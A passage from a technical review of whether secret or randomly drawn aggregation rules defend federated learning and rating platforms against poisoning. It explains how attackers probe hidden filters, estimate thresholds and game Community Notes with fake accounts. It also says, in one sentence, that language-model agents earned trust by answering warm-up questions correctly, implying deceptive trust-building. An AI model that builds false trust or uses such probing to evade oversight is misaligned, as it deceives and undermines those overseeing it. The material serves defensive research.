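An attacker can tailor an attack only to a rule that it knows or guesses correctly. An operator can make this harder by hiding the rule, by drawing a rule at random, or by doing both:

| Arrangement | Example | What the attacker gains from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fixed rule | The server always uses Krum but tells nobody | Full knowledge until the operator changes the rule |
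| Random draw from a public set | The server announces that it uses Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and draws one in each round | The current draw, which the server replaces in the next round |
| Random draw from a hidden set | The server draws in each round but doesn't say from which rules | The list of rules, but not the next draw |

Only the random draw works like a cryptographic key, since an old draw is useless to the attacker.

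### Drawing from a public set

In *MixTailor*, Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) proposed a server that picks one of M aggregation rules uniformly at random in every round, only after the updates have arrived. The attacker may know the server's data and code, every honest update and the full list of rules, but not which rule the server will pick.

They proved that the model still improves on average if an attack defeats few enough of the rules. Suppose an attack makes q of the M rules push the model in the wrong direction, each by at most D, while every other rule makes progress of at least β. The expected progress in a round is then at least

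β × (M − q)/M − D × q/M

which is positive if

M/q > 1 + D/β

If a defeated rule can do three times as much damage as a working one does good, M/q has to be more than 4, so the attack must defeat fewer than a quarter of the rules.

Only the share of defeated rules matters, so 16 versions of Krum that all fail under the same attack are no better than one. The 64 rules in the pool that Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues tested were 16 versions each of Krum, the median, the geometric median and Bulyan, with different ways of measuring distance. An attack that defeated every version of Krum would defeat a quarter of the pool.

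They expect most attacks to fail against most rules, because different rules have different weaknesses. In their experiments, the malicious workers send the average of the honest updates, reversed and multiplied by ε. A small ε, such as 0.1, defeats Krum because the false updates stay close to the honest ones. A large ε, such as 10, is normally needed to defeat the median. But on the CIFAR-10 photographs the median failed at both values, so a single attack could harm both rules.

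The theorem doesn't exclude an attack that defeats most of the pool. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that such an attack would be very hard to compute, because the attacker would have to solve a difficult optimisation problem for every rule. This is the weakest part of their case, because an attacker doesn't need the best possible attack on each rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's rule-agnostic attacks did serious damage to every older rule they were tested against.

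The experiments used 12 workers, two of them malicious. On handwritten digits, MixTailor came within about 1% of the accuracy of a server that averaged only the honest updates, both with ε = 0.1 and with ε = 10. In a harder test, the attacker tried four values of ε in every round and used the most harmful one:

| Rule | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates only | 97.6–97.7% |
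| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| Krum | 83–85% |

This comparison gives MixTailor an unfair advantage. The attacker could simulate the rule the server was about to use when that rule was Krum or the median. Against MixTailor, the attacker drew its own rule from the pool and chose the ε that did the most damage under that rule, but the server had usually drawn a different one. A better attacker would try each ε on all 64 rules and pick the ε that did the most damage on average.

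Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues limited their attacker so that it would use a similar amount of computation in all three cases. The stronger version would need 256 simulations per round. MixTailor's rules take about 5 milliseconds each on average, so the simulations would take 1.3 seconds per round, or about 18 hours over the 50,000 rounds of training. A real attacker could probably manage this, especially if it split the work between several processors.

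The MixTailor paper also acknowledges that under every attack it tested, some single rule in the pool did better than the mixture. MixTailor reliably beat only the worst rule. That is useful to an operator who doesn't know which rule is best, but one who does would do better to use that rule all the time. The choice of pool also matters, since removing Bulyan raised accuracy by about two points.

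### Hiding the set as well

Zhao and colleagues studied a server that also hides which rules it draws from. They point out that attackers might identify a hidden fixed rule by trying one attack after another, so they recommend that the server draw a new rule in each round.

Their main theorem is similar to the one for MixTailor but allows unequal probabilities. Suppose an attack makes some rules push the model backwards, by at most a, while the remaining rules still move it forwards by at least b. The model improves on average if the probability of drawing one of the remaining rules is more than

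a / (a + b)

With a = 3 and b = 1, this is 0.75, the same requirement as in the MixTailor example. An operator can meet it by giving more probability to the rules it trusts most, but has to know in advance which rules will resist the attack. The condition does not depend on secrecy, so it still applies if the operator publishes both the set of rules and their probabilities.

Secrecy enters through a separate argument. Let αᵢⱼ measure the harm that attack i can do when the server uses rule j. An attacker who knows the set and the probabilities can work out the average harm of each attack and choose the highest, which is

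maxᵢ Eⱼ[αᵢⱼ]

where Eⱼ is the average over the server's draws. An attacker who doesn't know the set has to choose an attack in some other way. If Eᵢ is the average over the attacks it might choose, then

Eᵢ Eⱼ[αᵢⱼ] ≤ maxᵢ Eⱼ[αᵢⱼ]

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a hidden server reduces the worst-case harm from a maximum to an expectation.

The inequality is correct, but it means only that an average can't exceed the largest number in it. An attacker therefore never does better by not knowing the set, but may do just as well, because one who happens to pick the strongest attack does as much harm as one who knows everything. The expectation on the left also depends on how the attacker chooses, which the operator can't control and doesn't know, so the operator can still promise only the maximum as a limit, as with a public set.

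To measure the benefit, Zhao and colleagues simulated 200 clients, with the server using 20% of them in each round. Between 2.5% and 10% of the clients were malicious, so a round included one to four malicious clients on average. The server trained on FEMNIST handwriting or CIFAR-10 photographs and drew its aggregation rule from Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. The attackers used the tailored attacks of Fang and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Attackers who knew the set of rules chose the attack that did the most harm across all four.

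The model lost less accuracy with a hidden set than with a public set or any of the four rules used openly on its own. The advantage held with 500 and 1,000 clients, and with both larger and smaller differences between clients' data.

However, the hidden and public sets contained the same four rules. The same attack would have done equal damage against either set, so hiding the set had a measured advantage only because the attacker chose a worse attack. Real attackers might choose better, because these four rules are among the best known, and anyone who suspected a random draw would probably include them in a simulation.

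Zhao and colleagues also tested three attacks that don't depend on the rule: random noise, wrong labels and LIE. All the defences, including the fixed public rules, held up about equally well against these, so secrecy made little difference. Zhao and colleagues didn't test Min-Max or Min-Sum, which also don't depend on the rule and had done much more damage in earlier tests.

Another version of their server did best. It computes the result of every rule, compares each with an update from a small trusted dataset, and is more likely to use a result that resembles this update. But the trusted data would also help a server whose rule is public, as they do in FLTrust, so this improvement doesn't measure how much secrecy helps.

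### What a random draw is worth

The benefit of choosing a rule at random depends on how much the rules' weaknesses overlap. The rough calculation below uses only the error rates that Fang and colleagues measured when they ran attacks designed for one rule against another.

Suppose the server draws one rule before training and keeps it for the whole run. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw, and has two attacks available, one designed for Krum and one for the trimmed mean. If the server uses Krum with probability p and the trimmed mean otherwise, the expected error rates are

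Krum attack: 0.70p + 0.15(1 − p)

Trimmed-mean attack: 0.14p + 0.25(1 − p)

More Krum makes the first attack stronger and the second one weaker. The attacker will use whichever is stronger, so the server does best where they are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.15, with an error rate of about 0.233. The same calculation for other choices gives the following results:

| What the server uses | Error under Krum attack | Error under trimmed-mean attack | Worse of the two |
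|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Krum 15% of the time, otherwise trimmed mean | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Median | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Krum 3.4% of the time, otherwise median | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Each of the three with equal probability | 0.343 | 0.197 | 0.343 |

A better public rule helps the operator more than randomising between weaker ones, at least on these figures. Replacing the trimmed mean with the best random mixture of Krum and trimmed mean would reduce the worst error from 0.25 to 0.233. Switching publicly to the median would reduce it to 0.20. Mixing a little Krum into the median would reduce it by only another 0.002.

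MixTailor's equal probabilities would be a bad choice here. The server would draw Krum in a third of the runs, and the Krum attack would ruin those runs, raising the expected error to 0.343. Even an attacker who tossed a coin to choose between the two attacks would cause an expected error of 0.27, more than either attack causes against the median alone.

The mixture of Krum and trimmed mean also depends on the draw staying secret for the whole of training. An attacker who discovered it could always use the matching attack, and the expected error would be

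0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.318

This is worse than using the trimmed mean openly. A server that redraws the rule every round avoids this risk, but the calculation doesn't directly apply to that case. Later rounds may repair the damage from one bad round, or the damage may accumulate.

The figures come from one simple classifier, attackers who saw only their own devices, and two attacks. A third attack that did moderate damage to both Krum and the trimmed mean could make the mixture worse, and a stronger attack on the median could remove its advantage. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's later tests on photographs, the median did slightly worse than Multi-Krum. Those tests still support the general point about better public rules, because the researchers' own defence, DnC, lost far less accuracy than the older rules, even against an attacker who knew everything about it except its random draws.

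### Choosing a rule by evidence

In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the server runs several rules in each round and then decides between them, rather than picking one at random. If it has some reference data (100 examples in the experiments), it tests each resulting model on that data and keeps the one with the lowest error. Otherwise, it passes the results of all the rules through a final filter.

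They tested this on 30 clients, with attackers who had access to all the clients' data. No individual defence they compared was best against every attack. Centred clipping, for example, which shortens updates that lie far from a running average of earlier ones, failed completely against an attack that exploits this average. Both hybrid defences kept the average loss of accuracy well below 10 points, even when 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious. On photographs, the hybrids took four to five times as long as Krum.

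This doesn't make the hybrids safe against a worst-case attacker. Without reference data, no rule can guarantee anything once half the clients are malicious. The version without such data still did well at 50%, so the attackers in this test can't have been using the strongest possible attack. Yue and colleagues then designed their own attack, Trapsetter, which leads the model to a solution that is close to the original but performs badly. They report that it increased the damage by 5% to 15% compared with the best earlier attacks and also worked against the hybrid defences.

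*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) compares random blocking with evidence-based blocking more directly. In its simulation, ten devices learn to recognise attacks that flood a network with traffic. Their accuracy reaches 92% by the fifth round without poisoning, but falls to 5% under one of the two poisoning attacks studied. The random defence blocks two or four devices in each round, while the other analyses network traffic to decide which devices to exclude. Under that attack, the traffic-based defence keeps out 92% to 96% of the malicious models and generally does better than random blocking. This is unsurprising, since blocking two of ten devices at random leaves 80% of the malicious ones in place on average.

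A server can also learn how to set trust weights. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) trains a policy to adjust clients' weights each round, rewarding it when the model is accurate and attacks fail. This policy may be harder to predict than a fixed formula, but an attacker who knows that the weights depend on past results has a reason to behave well at first. The language-model agents gained trust the same way, by answering their warm-up questions correctly.

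### Attackers who try again

Arguments for random defences predate this work on federated learning. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, considered spammers who guess which features a filter uses and then change those features. He added randomness both when training the filter and when using it. This made a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, more robust in his experiments on spam and network intrusions. Zhao and colleagues also cite a proof that for any fixed classifier there is a randomised one that does better, but only against attackers who don't randomise their own attacks.

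In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than a fixed version of it, and that designers should avoid it where possible if attackers may know how the defence works. They also found that fixed defences are easier to evaluate, and that removing the randomness doesn't weaken a defence that is truly robust.

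A fixed filter that stops a false contribution once will stop it every time, but an attacker could get past a random filter by resending the contribution. If the random filter stops it 90% of the time, an attacker who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once.

How serious this is for an aggregation rule depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues assume that a single round can't change the model's accuracy much, and leave other cases to future research. Under that assumption, an occasional failure is tolerable as long as most rounds make progress. If a single round can change accuracy a lot, even a rarely used weak rule is dangerous. A server that used a plain average in 1% of rounds would have a more than 99% chance of using it at least once in 500 rounds, and a single malicious client could then set the model to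 anything.

*FedStrategist* (2025) includes the plain average among its options, along with the median and Krum. The server chooses one each round based on the situation, not at random, so the risk may be smaller. But an attacker who could make the system look safe for one round might get the plain average when it wanted it.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

Secrecy is easiest to justify as an addition to a rule that is already safe without it. The operator then loses little if the secret gets out, and until it does, attackers may choose the wrong attack. Secrecy can make a large difference. Against AFA, attackers who couldn't see the honest updates did roughly twice as much damage when they knew the rule.

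That comparison covers only particular attackers and their way of guessing, so the operator can't treat it as a guarantee. A worst-case limit has to cover an attacker who guesses the rule correctly, so secrecy can't improve it. The operator also may not notice a leak, since attackers have no reason to announce it and can sometimes work out the rule by probing the system.

Hiding the rule helps least when attackers lose nothing by failing, as with the sellers in Kerr and Cohen's simulated markets who tried several kinds of fraud at once.

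Hiding the rule also prevents outside researchers from finding its faults. Khan and colleagues could show how to evade FLDetector because its designers had published the algorithm. If the algorithm is secret, the first person to find a weakness might well be an attacker. The operator can ask a few trusted experts to test it in private, but then has to rely on their judgement and discretion.

Designers of recent defences generally don't rely on secrecy. *ProDiGy* (2025) assumes that malicious clients know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates and coordinate their attack. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) also gives attackers full knowledge of the system, although the server learns the clients' weights during training. An operator can still hide such a defence, but the reported results don't depend on hiding it.

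### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also harm honest participants, who may need to know a rule to meet it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses this for systems that sort people into two groups, such as a lender's system for accepting or rejecting applicants. With some effort or expense, people can change how they appear to the system, and they do so if they expect it to help. If the rule is secret, they must act on an estimate of it. The *price of opacity* is the operator's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

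Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true credit score of at least 600. Applicants can raise their score by up to 50 points with tricks that don't make them more reliable, and they do just enough to qualify, so the lender sets the threshold at 650. If it publishes the threshold, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach 650 and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

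Now suppose the lender keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 640. Those with true scores from 600 to 639 raise their scores to 640. Those with true scores from 640 to 649 think they already qualify and do nothing. The lender rejects both groups, although all of these applicants are creditworthy. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, they make up 34% of all applicants.

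The loss is equally large if applicants underestimate the threshold by a single point, because they still stop short of it. Overestimates do less harm. If applicants believe the threshold is 660, only those with true scores below 610 think it is out of reach and give up, so the lender loses about 8% of applicants. Real applicants would probably leave a margin for error, which would reduce the loss.

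Hiding the rule can also help the operator if the published rule accepts some people it should reject. With a published threshold of 640, applicants with true scores from 590 to 599 could raise their scores enough to pass, and the lender would wrongly accept about 8% of all applicants. If the lender hid this threshold and applicants slightly underestimated it, those applicants would be rejected. But the lender would also wrongly reject everyone with a true score from 600 to 639, about 29% of applicants, so its error rate would rise by 21 percentage points.

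*Strategic Classification in the Dark* gives a condition for threshold rules of this kind. Under some technical assumptions, hiding the rule raises the operator's error rate exactly when the share of people whose outcome changes as a result is more than twice the error rate of the published rule. In the last example, hiding the rule changes the outcome for 37% of applicants and twice the published error rate is 16%, so the condition is met.

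The people in this model are not attackers, and all of them have the same estimate of the rule. In a rating system, the harm may fall mainly on honest users, who have less reason to study the rule than professional manipulators do. Suppose a site secretly ignores reviews from accounts less than a month old. An honest newcomer who reviews a purchase in the first week and never returns has no influence. Someone who sells fake reviews and suspects such a rule can wait a month before using new accounts.

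Federated learning largely avoids this drawback, because an honest phone computes the same update whatever rule the server uses. But if the filter is secret, participants with unusual data can't find out whether it is discarding their updates, so they can't object.

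## How attackers learn a hidden rule

Hiding a rule helps the operator only until attackers work it out. An attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the rule can usually watch how the system treats contributions, and each observation rules out some possibilities. How long this takes depends on what the system reveals and how much money or effort each attempt requires.

### Where the information comes from

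An attacker may not need to observe the system. An employee, a former contractor or a misplaced document can reveal the algorithm and all its settings. Even without a leak, published code helps an attacker by shortening the list of likely rules. Zhao and colleagues, who recommend that a server hide which rules it draws from, published their source code. Publishing code is good scientific practice, but if an operator used this code unchanged, an attacker could download it and learn the rules the server was meant to hide.

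A system reveals least if contributors learn only whether it accepted what they sent, for instance by seeing whether their review appears on the site. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), on oilfield sites that jointly train a detector of network attacks, measured how much such answers reveal about a different secret, the sites' own data. The system rejected fewer than 1% of honest updates, and acceptance had almost no correlation with how unusual a site's data were (−0.04 ± 0.25). An answer that is "accepted" 99% of the time carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so an attacker who wants to find a filter's limits has to send contributions that the filter might well reject.

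A displayed score reveals more. Suppose a site shows beta scores, and a seller with six positive and two negative ratings has a score of 0.70. An attacker who knows the formula adds a positive rating. The score rises to 0.727 if the site gives this rating full weight, or to 0.714 if it gives half weight. If the site shows three decimals, the attacker can work out an account's secret trust weight from one rating, provided nobody else rates the seller in the meantime. If the site rounds to one decimal, the attacker needs more ratings but can still estimate the weight by counting how many positive ratings it takes to change the display to 0.8. It takes two at full weight, four at half weight, or 20 at a weight of 0.1.

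A federated server sends out the whole new model, so a malicious client can compare it with what each candidate rule would have produced. In the ten-report example, sending 20 twice gave 12.0 under a plain average, 10.05 under the median and 10.00 under the filter. A trimmed mean with k = 2 would give 10.10. A result near 10 rules out the plain average at once. The other three are harder to tell apart, because the attacker can't see the honest reports, which change every round. If those reports follow a normal distribution and the attacker knows the true value is 10, the attacker needs about ten rounds to distinguish the median from the filter with reasonable confidence, and well over a hundred to distinguish it from the trimmed mean. But the attacker doesn't need to separate the median from the trimmed mean, since extreme values are the best attack on both.

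Krum is unusually easy to recognise because it returns one client's update unchanged. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious but behave honestly for now, and all clients are equally likely to be selected, there is an 89% chance that the model will change by exactly one of the malicious clients' updates at least once in ten rounds. Multi-Krum averages several updates, so attackers can't recognise it this way.

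An attacker can also learn the rule by trying attacks and seeing which one works. Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum did far more damage under Krum than under the trimmed mean or the median. An attacker could have identified Krum from a single trial, but could not have reliably told the other two apart.

### Finding a threshold by halving

Suppose an operator accepts any contribution within a secret distance of a known centre. The attacker knows only that this distance, the filter's width, is between 0 and 10. If acceptance is visible, each probe can halve the remaining range. With a true width of 3.7, the search goes as follows:

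| Probe | Distance sent | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Rejected | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | Accepted | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | Rejected | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.125 | Accepted | 3.125 to 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.438 | Accepted | 3.438 to 3.75 |
| 6 | 3.594 | Accepted | 3.594 to 3.75 |
| 7 | 3.672 | Accepted | 3.672 to 3.75 |

An attacker can always find the width to within 0.1 using seven probes, because halving a range of 10 seven times leaves about 0.08. Ten more probes would make the result about a thousand times more precise. A secret number is therefore very weak protection if attackers can probe freely and get reliable answers.

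Real systems often punish rejected probes. If an account loses its influence after one rejection, the attacker has to search more cautiously, and the number of probes depends on how many rejections it can afford:

| Rejections the attacker can afford | Probes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 7 |

An attacker who can be rejected only once must probe upwards in steps of 0.1, which takes 99 probes. A second account cuts this to 14, so the penalty works only if accounts are hard to get. Under a milder penalty, where the attacker must make up for each rejection with ten rounds of good behaviour, as in RECESS, the search in the example would take 27 rounds instead of seven.

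Delay can make the search very slow, though it doesn't change the number of probes. In one of Mouri and colleagues' simulations, the server picked 500 of 50,000 clients in each round, so a given client took part about once in 100 rounds. Seven probes by that client would take about 700 rounds, and the operator might have changed the width by then. Extra accounts help the attacker here too, because nine accounts probing at the same time can divide the range by ten and so find the width in two rounds.

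An attacker has to repeat probes when the answers are noisy. If one answer in ten is wrong, a single run of seven probes succeeds only 48% of the time. Sending each probe five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 94%, but requires 35 probes. If three answers in ten are wrong, reaching a similar success rate takes roughly 200 probes.

Fresh random draws change the problem, because there is no longer a fixed width to find. Suppose the server draws a new width between 0 and 10 for every contribution. A contribution at distance x gets through with probability 1 − x/10, so its average effect is

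x × (1 − x/10)

which is greatest at x = 5, where it equals 2.5. An attacker who had found a fixed width of 5 could achieve an effect of 5 every time. Someone who knows how the server draws the width can work out the best distance without any probes. Someone who doesn't would need about 400 probes at a single distance to estimate the chance of acceptance to within five percentage points. The attacker can still learn the odds, but not the next draw.

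### Filters with many features

Most filters use more than one number. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies *linear classifiers*, which multiply each feature of a message by a weight, add up the results and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker has a message it would like to send and wants to find the altered version it most prefers among those the filter accepts. It knows the features but not the weights or the threshold. It starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can find out whether the filter would block any other message it makes up.

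If the features are continuous, the attacker first turns the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter accepts it. The last feature changed is therefore one that matters. The attacker then finds the boundary along that feature by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and uses further searches to measure how strongly each of the other features counts in comparison. Finally, the attacker returns to its preferred message and changes only the feature with the greatest effect relative to how much the attacker minds changing it.

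Lowd and Meek proved that this gets as close as the attacker likes to the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most of the work is one search per feature, and making a search ten times more precise adds only three or four queries to it.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, are harder. Even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Yet if every change is equally bad for the attacker, the attacker can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without reconstructing the filter.

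Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The table shows the median number of queries:

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The altered messages typically needed 11% to 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and never over 50% more. In 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, the attacker found no feature to start from. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam could greatly reduce the number of queries.

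A spammer with a test account might manage 9,000 queries, but a buyer could hardly post 9,000 reviews unnoticed. The guarantee also assumes that the filter stays the same and that its output is never random. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to filters whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An example is a filter that accepts everything within a fixed distance of a centre.

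FLTrust's test is a linear classifier, because the sign of the cosine depends only on a weighted sum of the client update's values, where the weights are the values of the server's own update. But even a small network has about 200,000 parameters, clients aren't told directly whether their updates passed, and the server's update changes every round. An attacker using this method would need far longer than one round to find the weights, so they would be out of date by then.

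### Secrets that wear out

A random secret can be safe for one use but fail after many. The best-studied case is the *linear sketch*, which summarises a long list of numbers by a few weighted sums of its entries. For example, a sketch of three numbers might keep only x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. It can't distinguish (1000, −1000, 1000) from (0, 0, 0), because both sums are zero for each list. An attacker who doesn't know which sums the sketch keeps is very unlikely to pick such a list by chance.

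Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that an attacker can find a hidden rule from the system's answers. The system treats each list as a vector and uses a secret sketch, which measures the vector only in certain directions, to judge whether it is short or long. The attacker can submit any list but sees only this judgement. It sends random lists and keeps those that the system calls long, which on average lean slightly towards the directions that the sketch measures. Combining many of these lists reveals one direction almost exactly, and the attacker repeats the process to find the others. Once it knows nearly all of them, it can create lists that barely affect the sketch.

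If the sketch has r sums, the attack takes at most r rounds, and the number of queries is polynomial in r and in the error the system tolerates. It works on every linear sketch that is noticeably shorter than the original list, however much computing power the system has. The usual accuracy guarantee assumes that the input is independent of the secret. The first list meets this assumption because the attacker chose it without knowing anything about the sketch. Later lists depend on earlier answers, so the guarantee no longer applies.

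The simplest remedy is to use a new sketch for every query, but *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) notes that the total size then grows in proportion to the number of queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method by Hassidim and colleagues that combines the answers of several sketches and needs only about √t sketches for t queries. For 10,000 queries, that means about 100 sketches instead of 10,000.

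No method can do much better for estimating lengths. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, designed an attack that defeats any fixed sketch of k sums in about

k + α²k²

queries, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, where α is the relative accuracy that the system must achieve. For k = 1,000, that is about a million queries if α is 1, but only about 11,000 if α is 0.1. More accurate answers use up the secret faster. By the end, almost half the system's answers in one round are wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

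The attack works even if the system knows the attacker's method and changes how it answers after every query, as long as it keeps the same sketch. An operator who relies on a random secret therefore has to replace the secret, not just vary how the system uses it. DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's filter, does this by picking new random parameters each time. The theorems don't apply directly to federated learning, because the server doesn't tell clients how long their updates appear to be, but they are a good reason not to keep the same parameters throughout training.

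### What attackers have recovered in experiments

Few of these assumptions hold exactly in federated learning, so experiments are needed to show what an attacker can learn there. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) simulates an attacker that estimates the server's current trust weights. The attacker compares the loss of its own model with that of each new global model, converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and averages this number over five rounds. The simulation had ten clients and ran for 50 rounds.

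The server's weights settled within ten rounds, but the reported measure compares them with the clients' true types, not the attacker's estimates. The formula also suggests that these estimates may be poor. If the attacker's model has a loss of 0.50 and the global model 0.30, the formula gives a 45% chance that the server is using the attacker's update, and it would give only 47% if the update had raised the global loss to 0.40.

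*Reconstructing Trust Embeddings from Siamese Trust Scores* (Alpay, Alpay and Kilictas, 2025) claims to recover hidden information from the trust scores of 20 simulated devices. The method joins two series of ten scores into one list and appends their averages and spreads, so the result contains no information beyond the scores themselves.

Other attackers have done better by not trying to identify the rule. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021), the attacker measures the distance between the new global model and the false one it sent. If the distance is below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the false model got through. This gives one yes-or-no answer per round, much as in the halving example.

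*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes PoisonedFL, an attack that pushes the model in the same random direction in every round. The attacker runs a statistical test on past global models to check whether the model has been moving that way, and adjusts the strength of the push accordingly. The test can detect a small effect. For example, if the direction is a random plus or minus for each of 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 parameters should move in the chosen direction by chance, give or take 50, so 5,200 would be clear evidence that the attack is working. In most cases, PoisonedFL did more damage to defended systems than earlier attacks that had access to all the honest clients' models.

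In XFED, an attack by Mouri and colleagues, the clients work alone and don't test whether the attack is succeeding. They need only a rough estimate of how far they can push. The attack had a measurable effect with λ, the setting that scales the push, anywhere from 2 to 10. In the halving example, one accepted probe at a distance of 2 would place the width in a range that broad.

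## What deployed systems show

In controlled experiments, researchers can change what an attacker knows and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with a live platform, because its rule is either public or secret, and platforms also differ in their users, other protections and the rewards for manipulating them. Field evidence can still show which attacks people attempt, and sometimes whether they work.

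### How Community Notes ranks notes

Community Notes adds corrections to misleading posts on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note becomes visible to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the data, and releases new ratings after 48 hours. An attacker can therefore know nearly everything except the latest ratings.

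Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the ranking. (Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern there.) The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average level of all ratings and iᵤ is the user's leniency. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually matches political left and right. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's own helpfulness score, and X shows the note if this exceeds 0.40.

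The computer picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, point out that the penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. The table shows roughly what these settings give for raters of average leniency:

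| Ratings | Share who say "helpful" | Note's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 raters at −0.5 and 50 at +0.5, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.75 |
| 90 raters at −0.5 "helpful", 10 at +0.5 "not helpful" | 90% | 0.32 |
| 100 raters at −0.5, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.35 |
| The same 100, plus four at +0.4 who also say "helpful" | 100% | 0.54 |

A crowd from one side can't get a note published by itself, however large, but adding four accounts that appear to come from the other side is enough to push the note well over the threshold.

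X also filters raters by their record. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older page of the documentation, each rater has a score of

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of ratings that count and s is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The number h counts the times the rater called a note helpful that others strongly agreed was abusive. A rater with 24 matches out of 30 scores 0.8. One "helpful" rating for an abusive note reduces this to 0.47, which is below the cut-off of 0.66, and the final calculation then ignores all of that person's ratings.

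A rating counts towards this score only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the outcome was known. This stops people from building a record by copying old results, but an attacker who can predict the results can still build one.

The filter can also change how honest people rate. In September 2022, X began tying contributors' privileges to their agreement with final outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

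Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. That is plausible, but Twitter (now X) also changed owners in October 2022 and soon opened the programme to a much wider public. The data can't separate these causes. They also don't show that a secret formula would have prevented the shift, since people can conform knowing only that the platform rewards agreement.

### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

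Selvam and colleagues designed an attack that uses the published rule and data. It has two phases:

1. The attacker assigns each account a false viewpoint. The account then rates existing notes as a person with that viewpoint would, according to the formula.
2. Once the accounts are spread across the scale, they all rate the target note as helpful.

The first phase requires iₙ and fₙ for notes so new that X hasn't yet published their ratings. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict both numbers from a note's text. In a simulation on real data from January 2025, they gave 100 false accounts target viewpoints between −0.5 and +0.5. After 100 ratings each, the accounts' viewpoints ranged from about −0.4 to +0.4.

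They then calculated how many extra ratings a note would need to pass the threshold. The next table covers notes less than two weeks old, and shows the share that fewer than ten ratings could push over it:

| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
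| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes more extreme accounts than the simulated attacker managed to create. The figure for the accounts it did create is 7.0%. The attack could not succeed on the worst notes in either case, so it mainly threatens notes that already have some support.

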